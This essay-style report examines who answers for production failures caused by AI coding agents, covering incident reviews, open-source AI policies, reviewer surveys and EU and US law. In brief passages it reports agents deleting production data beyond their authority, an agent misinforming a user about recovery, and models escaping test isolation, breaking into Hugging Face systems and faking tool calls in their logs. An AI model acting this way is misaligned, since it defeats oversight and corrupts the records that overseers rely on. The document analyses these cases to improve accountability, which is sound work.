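Nobody has a reliable count of production failures caused by AI coding tools. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey of 300 senior engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% of whom said their organization had a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. Respondents also reported that their organizations put an average of 35% of AI-generated code into production before their engineers fully understood it. Undo, which ran the survey, sells debugging tools and benefits from alarming answers. "Linked to" could also mean anything from a deleted database to a typing error in generated code, and almost any large company that uses these tools everywhere will have had some incident involving them.

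paddo (2026), in *The Rollback Is the Product*, sets two other data sets side by side. In a survey of 200 engineering leaders by New Relic, a monitoring company, 94% rated AI-generated code better than human code at the time of review, yet 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. Faros AI, which analyses engineering data, found across 22,000 developers that merges without any review had risen by 31.3%. As paddo notes, neither company matched a reviewed change with its later failure, so the figures can't show that missing reviews caused the incidents.

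The outages of November 2026 show the risk of guessing why software failed. On 13 November the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded departures for over four hours, Microsoft's email service was down for most of the day, and several other large organizations had failures within days. Many people suspected an attack or AI. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with its outage, according to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026). Microsoft's initial report attributed the outage to a fix that engineers had shipped in July, with a bug that made servers lock up under a certain kind of load. *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026) found that AI contributed indirectly to some of the outages, because companies were rushing to patch security flaws that AI had discovered, and some patches broke things.

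Microsoft's bug had been in production for more than three months before it caused a problem. By then an agent's session would be long over, and a human author might not remember much either.

### How incident reviews work

After engineers restore a service, many companies hold an incident review, or postmortem. Someone reconstructs a timeline from logs, chat messages and interviews. The resulting document usually describes the harm, the conditions that contributed to it, and the follow-up tasks, each with an assigned person and a deadline. Amazon has used its version, called Correction of Error, for more than two decades and says it reviews incidents whether or not they affected customers.

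Many of these reviews are blameless, meaning participants agree not to punish people for honest mistakes. Software companies borrowed the idea from fields such as aviation and medicine. John Allspaw, then an engineering manager at the online marketplace Etsy, made the case for it in an influential 2012 essay, and Google's published handbook on running reliable services also recommends it.

The practical reason is that frightened people leave things out. If Ben expects to lose his job, he won't volunteer that he approved the price change after six minutes, which the shop needs to know. Mistakes also look obvious in hindsight. If the review concludes that Ben was careless, the shop may replace him with somebody who has the same queue and just as little time to review each change.

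The process is still accountable in Bovens's sense, because Ben has to explain what he did, and his colleagues can question him and judge the explanation. The consequences are mostly changes to the system, such as new tests, narrower permissions or a shorter queue, and companies usually keep a separate procedure for recklessness. One drawback is that a finance department that has just filed wrong accounts may feel that nobody has really answered for them.

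Many investigations used to end at "human error" before anyone had asked why the error was so easy to make. Brinsa objects that "rogue" now ends investigations of agents in the same way, since the word doesn't explain how the software got the power to do harm. At PocketOS, calling the agent rogue wouldn't explain why a file it could read contained a token with the right to delete a production volume. "User error" has the same weakness when a company uses it to clear its own tool.

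### When nobody can explain the reasoning

The most useful question in a blameless review is why an action made sense to the person who took it. A human author can explain that she thought only her own file read the prices, or that a colleague had told her the report was about to be retired. The company then knows which false belief to correct, and others may share that belief.

By the time of the review, the agent's session has ended. A new session can interpret the code but has no memory of writing it. Even within a single conversation, Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data, which is a much simpler question.

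A saved transcript is much better evidence, and in some respects it is better than a person's memory, which tends to become tidier over time. In the shop's review, the transcript might show that the agent searched the whole repository for code that read the prices, found Chen's report, and corrected it for cents, but could not have found out that finance copied the total by hand in the old format. Reviewers could then conclude that the agent lacked a fact that Chen knew.

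The reasoning a model writes in a transcript may not match what determined its output, and some logs are untrustworthy. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models escaped their isolation during cybersecurity tests and broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face. The review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Those tests were very different from ordinary coding, but the finding is a good reason to store logs where the agent can't edit them.

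The investigators increasingly use AI themselves. Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, finds Claude extremely good at reading logs, but he reports in *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026) that it still struggles to tell causes from coincidences. If the shop merged the price change and an unrelated payment change on the same afternoon, an AI investigator might blame the wrong one, and a maintainer who knows both files could correct it. In Undo's survey, 93% of the leaders said an AI hallucination had led to a wrong diagnosis of an incident.

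Boris Tane proposes that agents should respond to every alarm and call a person only when they can't solve the problem, and he has founded a company to do this. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, compares this to automating the control system of a plant, except that the automation is itself among the most complex software ever built. Tane's plan would spare engineers many night-time alarms, but they would handle only the hardest failures, without the practice that the easy ones used to give them.

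### The rules organizations have adopted

Organizations are adopting several kinds of rule, often in combination:

| Rule | Example | What it provides after a failure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named person for every change | The Linux kernel and LLVM | Somebody to question | The person may not understand the change |
| A label for AI use | The kernel's "Assisted-by" line | A way to find other changes by the same tool | Contributors can leave it out |
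| Approval by a senior engineer | Reported at Amazon, which denies it | An approver with more experience | Senior engineers become a bottleneck |
| Review scaled to risk | GitHub's option to limit Copilot's approvals to certain files | Evidence that dangerous changes got more attention | Some dangerous changes look harmless |
| No merging by agents alone | LLVM | A person who decided to accept the change | The decision can be a single click |

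The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, adopted written rules for AI-assisted contributions around the start of 2026. Kernel contributors already add a "Signed-off-by" line to certify that they have the right to submit their code. Under the kernel's guidance, an agent must not add that line, because only a person can make the legal declaration. The person who submits the code must review everything the AI generated and take full responsibility for it. An "Assisted-by" line should name the tool and the model version.

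LLVM's policy focuses more on reviewers' time. Contributors may use any tool, but they must read and check the result before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about it. Agents may not act in the project's online spaces without a person's approval, which rules out unsupervised pull requests and automatic review comments. LLVM also bars the use of AI tools on the easy issues it reserves for newcomers, because those issues are meant for learning.

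LLVM's requirement to answer questions comes closest to accountability in Bovens's sense, and reviewers can enforce it by asking. In *Own the Outer Loop*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues for something similar in companies. Before a change reaches users, he says, somebody must be able to explain why it is safe and what they will do if it isn't. He suggests recording what people understood when they accepted the change, what evidence they had, and who was accountable. An incident review would then have a record made before the failure, unaffected by hindsight.

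Some experimental evidence supports senior approval. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, advanced programmers fixed far more of an agent's silent faults than beginners did, though they still missed many. Senior engineers' time is also scarce. If three junior developers at the shop each produced ten AI-assisted changes a week, the senior engineer approving them would face the same 30 changes that Ben could not keep up with, and her approvals could easily become ritual.

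Projects already match review to risk without a formal rule. They merge agents' test changes without human review far more often than agents' bug fixes. Under a formal rule, a company must say in advance which changes are dangerous. The shop would surely have listed the payment file, but probably not a change to how prices are stored.

Most of these rules apply when somebody opens or merges a pull request, so they would not have prevented the deletions at Replit, AWS or PocketOS. Paddo argues that configuration, data and automation, rather than pull requests, triggered the worst outages of the past year. Some controls therefore have to work on the running system. The music service Spotify reviewed its testing, monitoring and ability to undo releases when its monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development*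 (2026). This is a sensible response to faults that no reviewer will catch, but it works only when the effects of a change can be undone. Rolling back the price change would fix Chen's report but leave the wrong total in the accounts.

### Evidence on whether the rules work

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* is the most detailed study of what reviewers want from such rules. It surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 pull requests written largely by AI. For eight kinds of change, respondents rated how likely they were to accept a change that had passed its automated checks without asking for more explanation. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely":

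| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk cleanup | 86.2% | 73.6% |
| Documentation | 85.4% | 66.9% |
| Added tests | 79.5% | 61.5% |
| Restructuring that should not alter behaviour | 52.3% | 19.7% |
| Performance | 23.0% | 12.1% |
| Code that does several things at once | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| Complex new features | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8.4% | 5.4% |

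The gap is largest for restructuring, where the author promises that nothing will change for users and tests can't fully confirm it. Reviewers seem to have relied on the human author's understanding to back up that promise. The researchers warn that the gaps are upper bounds, because the question about AI always came after the one about people and asked about additional human explanation.

Before reviewing an AI-written change, 66.5% of respondents wanted the tests to pass, 56.9% wanted a clear description, and 41.8% wanted evidence that a known person would maintain the code. Only 19.2% said they applied the same criteria to everyone. The most common reason for putting a change off was a vague, generic description. The study's term for the work that such changes push onto reviewers is "reviewability debt". Respondents considered stricter treatment fair when it was a response to the submitter's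 lack of effort, not to the use of AI itself.

Respondents could also propose a rule. Among 171 usable answers, the most common suggestion (36.8%) was to define which uses of AI are acceptable. Another 33.3% wanted evidence suited to the kind of change, such as a rollback plan for a database change, and 15.2% wanted risky changes sent to the people responsible for the affected area.

All of this is based on what reviewers say, and they may act differently. In the pull requests that Yu and colleagues studied, reviewers approved more of the agents' changes over time and commented less. The survey and pull request findings may both be true, since people who answer a survey about review probably care more about it than most, and many respondents worked on projects with their own conditions.

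There is less evidence about projects' written policies. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Of these policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 74% required human involvement and 51% required disclosure. It also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that projects with explicit policies had more disclosure, richer discussion in review and different code quality. Projects that write policies probably also review more carefully, so the policies may not be the cause of these differences.

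Strict rules may also have drawbacks. According to the same summary, Afroz and colleagues studied 294 repositories and found that the merge rate of one-time contributors was 18.18% lower than they would otherwise have expected. Defensive rules might explain some of the drop, but so might a surge in poor submissions. A newcomer whose first change isn't merged is less likely to later become a maintainer who understands the code.

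None of this research shows whether requiring a named person, a label or senior approval reduces failures or makes them easier to explain afterwards. A large company could test one of these rules by introducing it in different teams on different dates, counting failures and recording whether anyone could explain the change that caused each one.

### What the law adds

Legal duties apply mainly to companies, and legal authorities have shown little interest in assigning them to agents. Brinsa reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, has refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. On Brinsa's reading, responsibility will fall on the people who wrote the instructions, granted the authority and controlled the evidence.

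The EU's Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anybody was negligent. Suppose the shop also sold an app that controls heaters, and an agent's change made a heater overheat and start a fire. The shop would be liable as the app's maker, regardless of how much of the code Ben had read.

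Some of the developers Dorner and colleagues surveyed expected human review to remain partly as protection against lawsuits. Under this directive, review helps by preventing defects, but having reviewed the code is not a defence. The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not if it merely failed to understand its own code. A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person, so terms of service that make users responsible for an agent's output can only divide the cost between the provider and the shop.

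Records also matter because a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the maker doesn't comply. The court can also ease the claimant's burden of proof where technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove. A company that can't explain its own code would struggle to rebut such a presumption.

The directive would not help with the wrong total in Chen's report, because only individuals can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A volunteer who contributes agent-written code to such a project is therefore not liable under the directive, but a company that builds the project into its own product is.

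The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, also from 2024, covers products with digital elements, such as apps and connected devices. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security. They must send a fuller notification within 72 hours. For a severe incident, they must also send a final report within a month that describes the likely cause. Most of the Act's other duties start on 11 December 2027.

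These deadlines are the same whether a person or an agent wrote the flaw. They give a company a practical reason to keep someone who can quickly understand its code, although an agent may find the flaw fastest. The authorities are also a forum in Bovens's sense, because they are entitled to an account of what went wrong, but the deadlines don't require an explanation of why the author wrote the code that way.

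Audit rules come closest to regulating how a change gets approved. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the management of companies listed in the US must assess their controls over financial reporting, and auditors examine those controls at the larger companies. The law doesn't mention pull requests, but companies usually show that no one person can both write a change to a financial system and put it into production. This separation of duties is meant to prevent fraud as well as mistakes.

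If the shop were a listed company, the order file would probably fall under these controls, because its prices end up in the accounts. An auditor might pick 25 changes and check that each has an author and a different approver. A change written by Ana's agent and approved by Ana would pass a careless check because the record contains two names, even though Ana controlled both steps. GitHub blocks that combination for Copilot's agent, but if Copilot both wrote and approved the change, the record might still seem to show two participants when no person had written or approved it.

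Auditors can deal with this by asking who directed each identity. They would still be checking that two people were involved, which helps against a dishonest developer but much less against an honest mistake that both people missed. An auditor could also ask the approver to explain a few of the 25 changes, as the shop's manager might, but no law requires it.
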